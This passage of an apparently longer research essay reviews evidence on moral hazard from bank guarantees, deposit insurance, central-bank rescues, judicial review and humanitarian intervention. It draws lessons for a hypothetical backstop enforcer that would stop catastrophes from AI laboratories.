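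The effect is weaker when actors can protect themselves from each other. A bank that expects a rescue has less reason to limit its exposure to other banks, and Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that their result holds only if limiting exposure is expensive enough and the owners of rescued banks keep little enough. Banks might also make similar loans so that they succeed or fail together. In the model, rescues can weaken this incentive by reducing the threat of contagion, but they can strengthen it if the government is more likely to help when many banks fail at once. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski think the systemic insurance effect is most likely to dominate in a financial system that is close to crisis and has rules that leave little to the owners of rescued banks.

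For an enforcer's guarantee to make actors more careful, the most important condition is that other actors' failures pose a large danger. In the previous section's example, each of ten laboratories had a 0.43% risk of causing a catastrophe before a free enforcer arrived. The chance that one of the other nine would cause a catastrophe, and so waste a given laboratory's care, was only about 4%. The guarantee would therefore have to take away at least 96% of a rescued laboratory's value to make it more careful than it was without the enforcer. If a laboratory instead thinks its rivals have an even chance of destroying the world, it could keep nearly half of its value and still become more careful.

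The effect could therefore be strong among laboratories that think their own caution is pointless because somebody else will be reckless. For the guarantee to make them more careful, they would have to trust the enforcer to stop the others and expect it to be much less generous to them if they caused the danger themselves.

### What an intervention tells onlookers

American constitutional lawyers make a moral hazard complaint about judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate the constitution. If courts can do this, legislators may stop asking whether their laws are constitutional. Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, trace this concern to Thayer's *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*, first delivered as a lecture in Chicago in 1893. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet later called it the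 most influential article ever written about constitutional law (Moyn and Stern, 2025). His 1999 book *Taking the Constitution Away from the Courts* took up the complaint under the name "judicial overhang". The book belongs to a wider movement that, according to Fleming's *The Constitution Outside the Courts*, wants legislatures, executives and citizens to do more to protect constitutional norms.

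Fox and Stephenson examine the complaint with a model of a leader, a voter and a judge. The leader chooses between a normal policy and an extraordinary one, such as price controls or an intrusive surveillance program. The normal policy is usually right. A competent leader knows when it isn't, but an incompetent leader knows only the general odds. All three want the right policy, though the leader also wants to be reelected. The voter can't tell before the election whether the policy worked.

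If incompetent leaders always chose the normal policy, choosing an extraordinary one would prove a leader competent. So an incompetent leader who badly wants to win is tempted to choose an extraordinary policy too, without good reason to think it is right. Fox and Stephenson call this posturing.

Adding a judge who sometimes strikes down the extraordinary policy has two effects. The bailout effect makes posturing more attractive, because the judge may block a bad policy before it does harm. The legitimation effect usually makes posturing less attractive, because a ruling gives the voter evidence about the leader. Incompetent leaders are overruled more often than competent ones, so they can expect to gain less reputation from acting boldly.

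Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the leader cares about. If the leader cares almost entirely about reelection, being saved from a bad policy matters little, so the legitimation effect is stronger. This holds only if the judge upholds some extraordinary policies and strikes down others, and if each improvement in reputation gains the leader fewer votes than the last. If leaders care enough about policy that they wouldn't posture even without judicial review, review can't improve the policy and may make it worse. For leaders in between, either effect can be stronger.

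A judge who strikes down every extraordinary policy gives the voter no information, so the legitimation effect disappears and posturing either rises or stays the same. In one example, such a judge raises the rate at which incompetent leaders choose the extraordinary policy from 14.5% to 20%. The voter learns less about whom to reelect, but the final policy is right 80% of the time instead of 77%, because none of those choices takes effect.

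A more capable judge can also make the final policy slightly worse. In another example, a judge whose private information is little better than a coin toss defers to the leader, and incompetent leaders posture 12% of the time. When the judge's information is right 70% of the time, the judge acts on it, posturing rises to 15%, and the final policy is right 86.3% of the time instead of 86.4%. Better oversight therefore doesn't guarantee better results if people rely on it.

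Fox and Stephenson suggest that their analysis could apply to other kinds of oversight in which a reviewer checks someone who cares about their career. For it to apply to an enforcer, laboratories would have to depend on the good opinion of customers, investors or voters, and those people would have to hear about interventions before deciding whom to support. In the model, a ruling after the election still has the bailout effect but not the legitimation effect. Interventions would also have to fall more often on careless laboratories than on careful ones, because an enforcer that shut down every ambitious project would reveal nothing about the laboratories behind them.

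Even a public and well-aimed intervention might not embarrass a laboratory, because investors could take it as a sign that the laboratory had built something unusually powerful. Funding is also a problem if nearly all of it goes to the laboratory with the best reputation. In Fox and Stephenson's model, a judge can encourage posturing when the rewards for reputation rise steeply enough at the top, because a favorable ruling is then worth the risk of an unfavorable one. Fox and Stephenson found little evidence about how real court rulings affect public opinion of the officials involved, so the strength of the legitimation effect is uncertain even for courts.

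A superintelligent enforcer would also differ from Fox and Stephenson's judge, whose information is never good enough on its own to justify an extraordinary policy. If it were, an incompetent leader might propose the policy just to get the judge's opinion, much as a laboratory might release a model early to see whether the enforcer stops it. The judge in the main model can only uphold a policy or strike it down, but Fox and Stephenson also considered a judge who could make the extraordinary policy more burdensome for the leader. That judge could eliminate posturing if the burden were set accurately and the leader believed the judge would impose it.

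## What happened to banks when guarantees were given or withdrawn?

Governments usually guarantee banks in the middle of a crisis, when banks' risks are changing anyway, so it is hard to tell what the guarantee itself did. The most useful evidence comes from guarantees that began or ended for reasons unrelated to a crisis. Germany's public banks lost theirs in 2001 because private competitors had complained that the guarantees were an unfair subsidy.

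The decision affected two kinds of bank. The 452 savings banks belonged to local governments, took deposits, and lent to households and smaller firms in their own areas. The eleven Landesbanken were far larger. They belonged to the federal states and the savings banks, relied heavily on bonds for funding, and lent to bigger companies. Until 2001 the state guaranteed all the debts of both and had to give them enough capital to stay in business.

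The guarantees ended in stages. Debts taken on before July 2001 stayed guaranteed. Debts taken on between then and July 2005 were guaranteed only if they fell due by the end of 2015, and later debts had no guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) attributes the removal to a court decision, while *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) attributes it to a surprise compromise with the European Commission. In both accounts, the removal was unrelated to the banks' financial health.

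### Did the savings banks become more careful?

Gropp and colleagues examined the accounts of 87,702 business customers of the savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They gave each customer a Z-score, which combines five accounting ratios, such as profits to assets, and is higher for firms less likely to default. After the decision, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.7% higher and the average loan was 17.5% smaller. The banks dropped some risky customers and were even more selective about new ones. They also charged 0.88 percentage points more interest, even though their borrowers were safer. The interest estimate is the least certain of the three, because the 2010 version of *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* gave only 0.46 points. The other two estimates hardly changed between versions.

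The banks that took the most risk under the guarantee changed the most when it ended, as would be expected if it had been causing moral hazard. The average borrower's score rose by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier firms before 2001, compared with 0.08 at the rest. It is unlikely that the recession of 2002 and 2003 simply made every German bank more cautious, because Gropp and colleagues found that 877 other banks moved closer to insolvency over the same period while the savings banks moved further from it.

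The reason the savings banks changed is less clear. Gropp and colleagues point to market discipline, the pressure from unprotected lenders who charge a riskier bank more. But savings banks got about 60% of their funding from deposits, which had separate insurance before and after 2001. For this reason, Germany's official economic advisers argued in 2004 that the decision should not affect savings banks directly. The interest investors demanded on the savings banks' existing bonds did rise slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points above the risk-free rate. Yet those bonds kept their guarantee, so the rise is weak evidence that investors feared a default.

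Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same banks. They find that savings banks' funding costs rose because the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs, not because lenders were watching more closely. The higher costs made the savings banks' future profits less valuable, and the banks then took more risk. One result in Gropp and colleagues' data fits this poorly, since savings banks had safer borrowers where the local Landesbank's credit rating had been cut more. Still, two careful studies of the same event found effects in opposite directions, so the 7.7% is weak evidence by itself.

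### Why the Landesbanken took more risk

The evidence on the Landesbanken is more one-sided. Fischer and colleagues studied 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all of them large loans that several banks made together. A Landesbank led about a quarter of the loans. Before July 2001, Landesbanken and other banks lent to similarly risky companies at similar rates. Afterwards, relative to other banks' borrowers, the average Z-score of the Landesbanken's borrowers fell by 0.52 and the interest rate they paid fell by 0.54 percentage points.

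These companies' scores kept falling relative to those of other banks' borrowers for years after the loans, so the Landesbanken had probably not spotted strengths that were missing from the accounts.

Fischer and colleagues attribute the change to the value effect, because the Landesbanken were about to lose the cheap borrowing that the guarantee gave them. The change was largest at the banks with the most to lose. After July 2001, the Landesbanken whose credit ratings would fall by four or more steps without the guarantee lent to riskier companies than the other Landesbanken did, and charged them about half a percentage point less.

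The four-year transition probably made matters worse. Landesbanken could still sell guaranteed bonds until July 2005, and they sold as many as they could use. Bayern LB sold 14 times as much in those four years as in the two years before. Much of the money appears to have gone into investment vehicles that held mortgage-backed securities and other assets, and funded them with debt that had to be renewed every few weeks. By the end of 2006 the Landesbanken's exposure to such vehicles was €97 billion. Sachsen LB's exposure equalled 37% of its total assets. From 2007 several Landesbanken needed bailouts. The guarantee's end can't explain all of this, because Landesbanken already backed 6% of the world market for such short-term debt in 2000, compared with 8.4% in 2006.

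### How one decision could push banks in opposite directions

A simple example shows roughly what happened to the Landesbanken. Suppose a bank's future is worth 100 and a risky loan would add 10 percentage points to its chance of ruin. The loan is worth making only if it brings in more than 10 in extra profit. If the bank then learns that it will lose its cheap funding, which cuts the value of its future to 60, the loan needs to bring in only more than 6.

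A savings bank that lives mostly on insured deposits has less to lose from the decision. Its future might still be worth 95, so the loan would have to bring in 9.5. If its lenders also charged it 2 more for taking the risk, the loan would have to bring in 11.5, and the bank would turn down some loans it used to make, as in Gropp and colleagues' account. If the lenders charged nothing extra, the figure would stay at 9.5 and the bank would become slightly less careful, as Körner and Schnabel found. The two studies disagree mainly about whether lenders were monitoring the savings banks' risk.

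One difficulty for Gropp and colleagues is that the savings banks' new debts were also guaranteed until 2005, so lenders had little reason to charge more before then. The savings banks may have been preparing for the change, since their average loan ran for four to five years and many loans made after the decision would still be outstanding when they had to borrow without a guarantee. The Landesbanken put off borrowing without a guarantee by issuing large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could.

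Size may also matter, because a government can let a small savings bank fail more easily than a Landesbank. Fischer and colleagues describe the Landesbanken as exchanging an explicit guarantee for a weaker, unwritten one. These banks had less to lose than before but could still hope for a rescue.

Investors seem to put a price on unwritten guarantees. Puente (2020), in *Implicit and Explicit Government Guarantees and Their Impact on Bank Risk*, used option prices to estimate how much investors feared a steep fall in US banks' shares. After the 2008 crisis, this fear was 64% higher than before for banks with less than $50 billion in assets, but roughly unchanged for larger banks, which Congress had by then labelled as important to the whole financial system. Stricter regulation of the larger banks could explain the difference. But when the US government's credit rating fell in August 2011,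 fear rose for the larger banks relative to the smaller ones, which is what we would expect if investors were counting on the government to rescue them.

The Landesbanken rushed to use their guarantee before it expired, and retiring a backstop enforcer could cause a similar rush. If laboratories knew the date in advance, one with a dangerous project would have a reason to attempt it while the enforcer was still there. Laboratories that expected the world to become much more dangerous afterwards would also have less of a future to protect.

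### When governments insure deposits

Russia, by contrast, introduced a guarantee. At the end of 2003 it passed a law insuring the deposits of households, but not those of firms. The limit was 100,000 rubles per deposit, which fully covered 98% of the accounts in the scheme at the start of 2005. Before the law, Russians had reason to watch their banks, because a crisis in 1998 had ruined many of the largest ones and cost tens of thousands of depositors their money.

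Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2021), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk*, reasoned that Russia's deposit insurance law would change a bank more if more of its deposits came from households. They had shown in earlier work that households, relative to firms, paid less attention to a bank's capital once they had insurance. On average, private Russian banks got 69% of their deposits from firms. Over about five years after the law, a bank that got only 45% from firms saw its reserves for bad loans grow by some 25 percentage points more than the average bank's, and its overdue loans by 13 points more. In the five years before the law, the same kind of bank had done better than average on both measures.

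Household-funded banks might have suffered more in the 2009 recession for reasons unrelated to insurance. To check this, Karas and colleagues looked at state-owned and foreign banks, whose depositors already expected the state or a foreign parent to protect them. Relying on households generally did not become riskier for these banks after the law. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant in 11 of 18 versions of the test, which is reasonable support given only 77 state-owned and foreign banks at the start of 2004.

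Karas and colleagues also describe similar findings from other countries. Bolivian banks began making riskier loans after the government introduced deposit insurance in 2001, according to Ioannidou and Penas. In the United States, *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?* (Lambert, Noth and Schüwer, 2013) found that risky lending increased most at the banks that gained the most insured deposits when Congress raised the insurance limit in 2008.

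Deposit insurance may encourage banks to take more risk, but it also removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, so this evidence doesn't settle whether insurance causes more banks to fail. Puente tried to measure both effects using a 2005 law that raised the insurance limit for US retirement accounts from $100,000 to $250,000. Banks that relied heavily on these accounts should have responded most. But such banks might differ in other ways, so Puente also predicted each bank's reliance on the accounts from the share of older people in the counties where it had branches.

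After the change, banks with more retirement deposits held fewer liquid assets (those they could quickly turn into cash) and borrowed more relative to what they owned, but these effects were modest. At banks that relied more than average on these deposits, liquid assets fell by about 0.4% of total assets relative to other banks. The typical bank held 26% of its assets in liquid form. Puente found no sign that the banks made riskier loans, though the available data were poorly suited to detecting this.

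During the financial crisis, however, banks with more retirement deposits did better. Puente compared about 400 banks that failed or took government aid between 2008 and 2010 with 400 that did neither. The estimated chance of failing or taking aid was 19.9% for the fifth of banks with the most retirement deposits and 57.5% for the fifth with the least. Both figures are far too high for banks in general, because Puente chose a sample in which half the banks had failed or taken aid, compared with about 5% of all banks. Adjusting for this gives chances of roughly 1% and 6%.

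In the terms of the worked model, this looks like a partial offset, with less care but fewer failures. But the 2005 law may not be the reason fewer banks failed. In October 2008 the government raised the limit for all deposits to $250,000, so retirement accounts had no special protection for most of the period in which Puente counted failures. Banks with many retirement accounts also tended to hold more capital and more liquid assets, and may have been run more cautiously. However, Puente found no clear link between retirement deposits and failure from 2011 to 2015, when every deposit had the same limit. If cautious management explained the earlier gap, it should have reduced failures in those years too. But that test used only 364 banks and could have missed a smaller effect.

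Puente also cites a cross-country comparison by Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) that found the same pattern. Banks in countries with deposit insurance took more risk before the 2008 crisis and were safer during it. However, countries with and without deposit insurance differ in many other ways.

### Who borrows from a lender of last resort?

Deposit insurance and the German guarantees promised future help. The European Central Bank's lending during the European debt crisis shows what banks did with help that was already available. From late 2008, the ECB lent eurozone banks as much as they wanted, provided they pledged suitable assets as security.

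Drechsler, Drechsel and colleagues (2016), in *Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?*, matched weekly records of last-resort loans to the assets each bank pledged between August 2007 and December 2011. They used banks' pre-crisis credit ratings to judge which were short of capital. After May 2010, a bank whose rating was one standard deviation lower was 11.2 percentage points more likely to borrow, borrowed 14.6% more, and pledged riskier assets.

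Weak banks used some of the money to buy more of these assets, especially the government bonds of troubled countries such as Greece and Portugal. About a third of the troubled countries' bonds that banks had pledged to the central bank moved from strong banks to weak ones. Drechsler and colleagues argue that panic, the usual reason for such loans, doesn't explain this. The pattern also appears among banks in countries that had no runs, and a bank facing a panic needs cash to keep the assets it already owns, not to buy more.

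The central bank's loan terms made risky bonds attractive. At the end of 2010, a bank could borrow €96 from the central bank against €100 of five-year Portuguese government bonds, but only €90 from a large private exchange. With the central bank's loan, it needed €4 of its own money instead of €10, so it could hold two and a half times as many bonds with the same money. Safe German bonds offered no such advantage. The central bank charged more interest than private lenders, but the weak banks still borrowed from it.

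For a bank close to failure, this can be a sensible gamble. If the bonds recover, the owners keep the gains, but if they don't, the bank fails and its creditors bear much of the loss. Governments may also have pressed their banks to buy the national debt, which would explain why weak banks favoured their own country's bonds. Drechsler and colleagues think both motives played a part. They don't conclude that the lending did more harm than good, since it may have helped prevent a government default or the break-up of the euro.

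Laboratories that are running out of money or losing a race resemble weak banks in having little future to protect. The European evidence suggests that an average can hide how this group behaves. Most laboratories might stay as careful as before under an enforcer, but a few desperate ones could still create a serious problem by taking more risk. The central bank was also poorly placed to deal with weak banks, because national regulators supervised them and it could not restructure them. An enforcer that had to wait until the last moment would be in a similar position.

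### How far the banking evidence carries over

These guarantees all protected banks or their creditors without taking away the risky business, so the evidence applies mainly to enforcers with a low intervention cost.

These studies also mostly examined changes to protection that already existed in some form. The US reform raised a limit on one type of account, and Germany left deposit insurance in place. An enforcer would introduce protection against catastrophe where there had been almost none, so the modest effects in some of these studies don't imply that its effect would be modest.

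Much of the moral hazard in banking arises because guaranteed depositors and bondholders stop watching the bank, which then takes more risk. A laboratory's investors already have less reason to watch for catastrophe, because charging a higher return would not protect them from an event that would kill them. They do have reason to watch for ordinary failures, such as a faulty product that drives customers away, and they would still have that reason if an enforcer stopped only catastrophes. Governments are perhaps more like depositors, because they might inspect laboratories less if they trusted the enforcer.

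Deposit insurance prevents some bank failures just by existing, because depositors who trust it don't start a run. An enforcer would mostly lack this advantage. Trust in the enforcer could calm a state that fears invasion, but it wouldn't make a badly tested model safe, so the enforcer would have to find the model and stop it.

Bank losses are also common and usually partial, so researchers can study them. Gropp and colleagues had 230,562 yearly observations of borrowers, and Puente could count some 400 troubled banks within five years of the reform. Nobody could wait for a similar number of catastrophes. The nearest substitute would be a public record of the enforcer's interventions, together with evidence of how much laboratories tested before and after the enforcer arrived. Researchers could use this to tell whether laboratories had become less careful, but not how often the enforcer would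 fail. Without that failure rate, nobody could tell whether the enforcer's protection made up for the lost care.

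## Does the expectation of central bank rescue lead investors to take the same risks together?

A last-resort loan goes to a particular bank, but the central bank put protects the whole market. When the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates after a crash, it supports the price of almost everything investors own, whoever took the risks. The Fed has never promised this help, and it comes only when the whole market falls, so an investor who loses money while everyone else is doing well gets none.

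In the worked model's terms, the put has an intervention cost of about zero, since investors keep everything they own. But the model leaves out another effect. If help comes only when many people are in trouble at once, an investor may be safer holding the same risky assets as everyone else.

### How the Federal Reserve responds to falling markets

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, examined stock prices between meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. From 1994 to 2008, a 10% fall predicted a rate cut of 32 basis points (0.32 percentage points) at the next meeting and 127 basis points within a year. Rises in the market mostly didn't predict rate changes. From 1982 to 1993, falls didn't predict cuts.

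Bad economic news could have caused both the falls in stock prices and the cuts in interest rates, even if the committee ignored the stock market. So Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen searched the minutes of 184 meetings from 1994 to 2016, and found 975 mentions of the stock market. The committee tended to cut rates after members mentioned falling stock prices, but it didn't tend to raise them after members mentioned rising prices. When members gave a reason for their concern, it was most often that people who had lost money on shares would spend less.

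The Fed doesn't seem to have overreacted. After a 10% fall, its staff cut their forecast of growth over the next year by about 1 percentage point. Private forecasters made similar cuts, and growth typically slowed by about that much. So the Fed may have been trying to protect the economy, and protected investors as a side effect. Likewise, an enforcer that prevents catastrophes could lead reckless laboratories to expect rescue, even if it has no wish to help them.

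Investors worked out for themselves that the Fed tended to ease policy in crises. The first newspaper article Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found about the Fed put, from February 2000, listed four crises since 1987 in which Alan Greenspan had done so. Coverage jumped in 2007 and again in 2018, when people wondered whether the new chairs, Ben Bernanke and Jerome Powell, would do the same.

Fed officials knew that the put could encourage risk-taking, but Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen think it unlikely that the committee cut rates any less because of moral hazard. They describe their evidence as suggestive. In the transcripts of meetings up to 2013, they found only 13 explicit mentions of the put, none before 2007. Several officials, including Bernanke, denied that the Fed was following such a policy. Of the 2,102 votes that committee members cast between 1994 and 2018, only 25 were dissents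 that raised the worry that easy policy encouraged risk-taking.

### Do investors take more risk because of the put?

There is good evidence that investors expect governments and central banks to rescue falling markets, but much weaker evidence that they take more risk as a result.

The evidence about expectations comes mainly from option prices. Investors can buy put options, which work like insurance against a fall in share prices, for each large bank separately or for an index of the whole financial sector. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2011), in *Too-Systemic-To-Fail*, found that before the 2008 financial crisis, insuring the banks separately against a severe fall cost 0.8 cents more per dollar than insuring the index. During the crisis, it cost 3.8 cents more. Bank shares were moving together more closely by then, which should have narrowed the gap because the two kinds of insurance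 were more likely to pay out at the same time. Kelly and colleagues argue that the gap widened because investors expected the government to save the sector as a whole, but not necessarily any particular bank. In their model, this expectation accounts for as much as half of the sector's value during the crisis.

Investors formed a similar belief about corporate bonds in March 2020, when the Fed announced that it would buy them. The bonds gained between $500 billion and $1 trillion in value, although the Fed bought less than $15 billion of them. *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) uses option prices to estimate what investors thought the Fed would do in different circumstances. If bonds would otherwise have lost 30%, investors expected the Fed's help to raise their price by 35%, leaving a loss of about 5%. If bonds would have gained 10% anyway, investors expected the Fed to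 add only 1%.

Investors seem to have kept expecting support after the crisis. Insurance against a crash in corporate bonds used to become more expensive when insurance against a stock market crash did, but this link disappeared after the Fed stepped in. Haddad and colleagues point out that investors who expect support in every crash might choose their bonds less carefully, but they didn't test whether this happened.

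*The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking* (An, Harren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test. It covers the 24 largest US banks and 84 scheduled Fed announcements between 2013 and 2023, and uses option prices to measure how much each announcement changed the perceived danger of a collapse in each bank's shares. It then examines the 159,443 business loans the banks made within 25 working days of an announcement. Large loans like these take weeks to arrange, so most borrowers had probably applied before the announcement, and any change in the loans should mainly reflect the banks' decisions.

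Banks made riskier loans after announcements that reduced this danger, but the effect was small. When the danger fell by one standard deviation, the average loan's safety rating fell by about 0.02 standard deviations. Even a fall of 2.6 standard deviations would raise the chance that a loan belonged to the riskiest of four categories by only about 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.2%. The effect was stronger at banks that faced more competition and at those that rewarded managers for short-term results.

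A Fed announcement can also make a bank safer in other ways, such as by making its funding cheaper, so the study doesn't cleanly test whether banks were counting on a rescue. It also relies largely on differences between banks, so it could miss an increase in risk that they all took on together. And it measures responses to small changes in protection, while the put as a whole might have a larger effect.

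Other evidence is also inconclusive. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that before the 2008 crisis, broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients, borrowed more when markets looked calm. They found no such pattern among households or in the financial sector as a whole, and the link for broker-dealers was not statistically significant once they included the years after the crisis. Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, estimates a larger effect. Banks' leverage, their reliance on borrowed money, fell by about 3 percentage points after 2010, and Falasconi attributes half of this to weaker expectations of a bailout. But that estimate depends on a model, and it concerns bailouts of banks, not the central bank put.

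### Why it can pay to fail together

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, explain how rescues could lead banks to take the same risks. In their model, a bank can grow as large as possible on short-term debt, or stay smaller and keep enough cash to survive a crisis. If a crisis comes, the central bank can cut interest rates to save the banks that lack cash. But a rate cut affects the whole economy. It keeps bad projects going and makes later crises more likely, and these harms are much the same however many banks need saving. The central bank will therefore accept them to save most of the banking system, but not to save one bank.

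Each bank's best choice then depends on what the others do. If the others hold cash, a bank that held none would be alone in trouble and get no help, so every bank chooses to hold cash. If the others hold none, the central bank will have to cut rates in a crisis, and a bank that holds cash gives up growth for nothing. The same banks under the same central bank could therefore all be cautious or all reckless, depending on what they expect of each other. A few banks that misjudge the danger can also make the rest more willing to take risks by making a rescue more likely.

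Farhi and Tirole then let each bank choose the circumstances in which it is likely to fail, while keeping its overall chance of failure the same. All the banks choose the same circumstances, so they are likely to fail at the same time. It doesn't matter which circumstances those are.

Suppose two banks can each lend to property developers or to farmers. Each sector has an independent 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, and a collapse ruins any bank that has lent to that sector. Failing alone costs a bank's owners 100. If both banks fail, the government rescues them and each bank's owners lose only 20.

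| The banks lend to | A given bank fails alone | Both banks fail | Expected loss per bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sectors | 9% | 1% | 9.2 |
| The same sector | 0% | 10% | 2 |

Each bank does much better by lending to the same sector as the other. They don't need to agree to do this, because the second bank can copy the first. Each bank still has a 10% chance of failing, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would see no change. But they are ten times as likely to fail together.

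The banks may also have a reason to invest in different sectors. Farhi and Tirole describe earlier work by Acharya and Yorulmazer in which a surviving bank can profit by buying its failed rival. In the example, the banks would prefer different sectors only if this profit exceeded 80, the amount a rescue saves the owners.

The value effect could even make a bank more careful about risks it faces alone, since it has to survive those to benefit from a market-wide rescue. Lucchetta, Moretto and Parigi (2018), in *Systematic Risk, Bank Moral Hazard, and Bailouts*, find something similar in a model of one bank that screens its loans at the start and may need government help later. A more generous rescue policy makes the bank screen more carefully when the risks outside its control are high, but less carefully when they are low.

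It would be hard to confirm collective moral hazard just by showing that banks hold similar assets. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (2025) finds that banks with financial ties have a reason to invest alike regardless of how the authorities deal with bankruptcies. A bank that would fail if its partners did gains little from investments that do well only when theirs do badly.

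### An enforcer that waits for combined danger

A backstop enforcer would create the same incentive if it intervened only when the total danger to the world was high enough. For example, it might leave a serious accident at one laboratory to the courts but step in if two laboratories had such accidents at once.

Suppose two laboratories each have a 10% chance of a serious accident. They can build on the same model, so that they share its flaws and have accidents together, or on different models with unrelated flaws. If only one laboratory has an accident, it loses 50. If both do, the accidents combine into a catastrophe in which each loses 100, unless the enforcer stops it, which it does 90% of the time. When the enforcer succeeds, the laboratories also avoid the losses from the accidents themselves and bear only the intervention cost.

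| | Expected loss with different models | Expected loss with the same model | Catastrophes, given the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 5.5 | 10 | 1% |
| Intervention cost of 0 | 4.6 | 1 | 1% |
| Intervention cost of 50 | 5.05 | 5.5 | 0.1% |

Without an enforcer, the laboratories prefer different models. An enforcer with no intervention cost leads them to prefer the same one. Near-catastrophes then become ten times as common and catastrophes stay at 1%, so the shared choice fully offsets the enforcer's protection, even though each laboratory is as likely to have an accident as before. To prevent this, the enforcer has to make failing together worse for the laboratories than failing alone, which in this example takes an intervention cost of more than about 44.

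Farhi and Tirole's central bank waits for many failures because its tool is blunt. An enforcer that could disarm an invading army without hurting anyone could presumably stop one laboratory without disturbing the rest. It would have to wait only if its mandate required it to. Applying the threshold to each project separately would avoid the problem, though the enforcer would then intervene more often.

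But some dangers might arise only in combination. For example, AI agents that are harmless in small numbers might become dangerous if many laboratories released them. Farhi and Tirole recommend requiring banks to hold enough cash to survive a crisis, so that the central bank has no reason to rescue them. A similar rule might require each laboratory to be able to shut down its own agents without the enforcer's help. Breaking up large banks achieves nothing in Farhi and Tirole's model, because many small banks that fail together need the same rescue. Dividing AI development among more laboratories would likewise do little if they all relied on the same AI model or safety method.

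Laboratories would plausibly share models and methods to save money, and an enforcer of this kind would plausibly remove one of their reasons to pay for something different. They seem unlikely to choose a model for its flaws.

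## Does the prospect of outside military rescue encourage rebellion and reckless policy?

Humanitarian intervention is the closest human case to a backstop enforcer because an outside power uses force to stop a massacre, whereas central banks use money to protect investors. A promise of rescue could make the group it would protect bolder, but it could also make the government that might attack that group more cautious.

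In 2005 United Nations members accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They agreed to use force if peaceful means failed, but only case by case. This made the promise much less reliable than an enforcer's guarantee.

### How a promise of rescue could lead to a massacre

Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that the promise of intervention causes some of the killing it is meant to prevent. A weak group that rebels alone can expect the state to defeat it and perhaps to massacre its civilians. If the group expects outsiders to step in, rebellion looks less risky and more likely to succeed, so some groups rebel that otherwise would not. The state then retaliates against civilians. Outsiders arrive too late, or with too little force, to prevent the killing, but they may still help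 the rebels win, which encourages other groups to rebel.

There is good evidence that massacres often follow rebellions. Kuperman cites Harff and Gurr, who found that in at least 30 of 44 episodes of mass killing between 1943 and 1988, the victims' group had first challenged the state's authority. Valentino and colleagues found that mass killing became 18 times as likely when the threat from guerrillas and civilian support for them both rose from moderate to high. Kuperman acknowledges that some of the causation may run the other way, because atrocities can drive civilians to support guerrillas.

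The argument covers two kinds of behavior. Some rebels accept a high risk of retaliation because they expect rescue. Others attack in order to provoke retaliation, because they expect civilian deaths to bring the outside intervention they need. Kuperman compares the second kind to insurance fraud, such as arranging the theft of a car insured for more than its value.

In the worked model, a guarantee backfired if the rescue left the actor better off than if nothing had gone wrong. This is true of rebels who gain their own state through a rescue. Their leaders may also lose little personally, since most of the people who die had no part in the decision to rebel.

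### What the leaders of Bosnia and Kosovo expected

Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders of each of two groups that fought Serb forces in the 1990s, the Muslims of Bosnia and the Albanians of Kosovo. He wanted to find out why anyone would start a war that they seemed certain to lose. He concludes that the leaders expected outside rescue. He rejects three other explanations: that they did not expect retaliation, that they expected a massacre whatever they did, and that they thought they could win alone.

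Yugoslavia began to break up in June 1991. When Croatia seceded, the Serb-dominated Yugoslav army and Serb irregulars took about a third of its territory within months. Bosnia was more weakly armed than Croatia, and Serbs made up more than twice as large a share of its population, so its Muslim leaders had reason to expect worse. They negotiated and accepted two plans to avoid war, first to stay in what remained of Yugoslavia and then to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before seceding, but they backed out of both.

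In March 1992 Bosnia declared independence. Serb forces soon took about 70% of the republic, and some 100,000 people died over the next three and a half years, most of them Muslims. The 1995 peace agreement divided Bosnia much as the canton plan would have.

The officials told Kuperman they had known their forces were too weak to defend the country, but had believed foreign governments would protect a state they had recognized. Most had expected at least several thousand deaths before help came.

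The timing of the secession fits this account. A government relying on its own army would have had reason to secede in the summer of 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia, or to wait until its forces were ready. The Muslims held off that summer because foreign governments weren't yet ready to recognize Bosnia, then seceded the following March, months before their militia was ready, because they feared that the offer of recognition would lapse.

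However, most of the officials said they would have seceded even with hindsight, but only after acquiring more weapons and more foreign support. The prospect of rescue may therefore have changed when and how Bosnia seceded more than whether it did. Kuperman thinks that without this prospect, the Muslims might have accepted the cantons and avoided the war.

Besides offering protection, American officials urged Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, to drop the canton plan. Moral hazard is an unwanted side effect of protection, so the term is hard to apply when the protector knowingly encourages the risk. Rauchhaus objects to the term for a different reason, discussed in a later section, which is that rebels act in the open.

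Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. Serbia revoked its autonomy in 1989, and for most of the next decade the Albanians responded with boycotts and by running their own schools and clinics. In early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full rebellion. One of its commanders, Emrush Xhemajli, told Kuperman that its attacks had no military value and that winning depended on international support. Dugi Gorani, who negotiated for the Albanians, said that "the more civilians were killed, the chances of international intervention became bigger."

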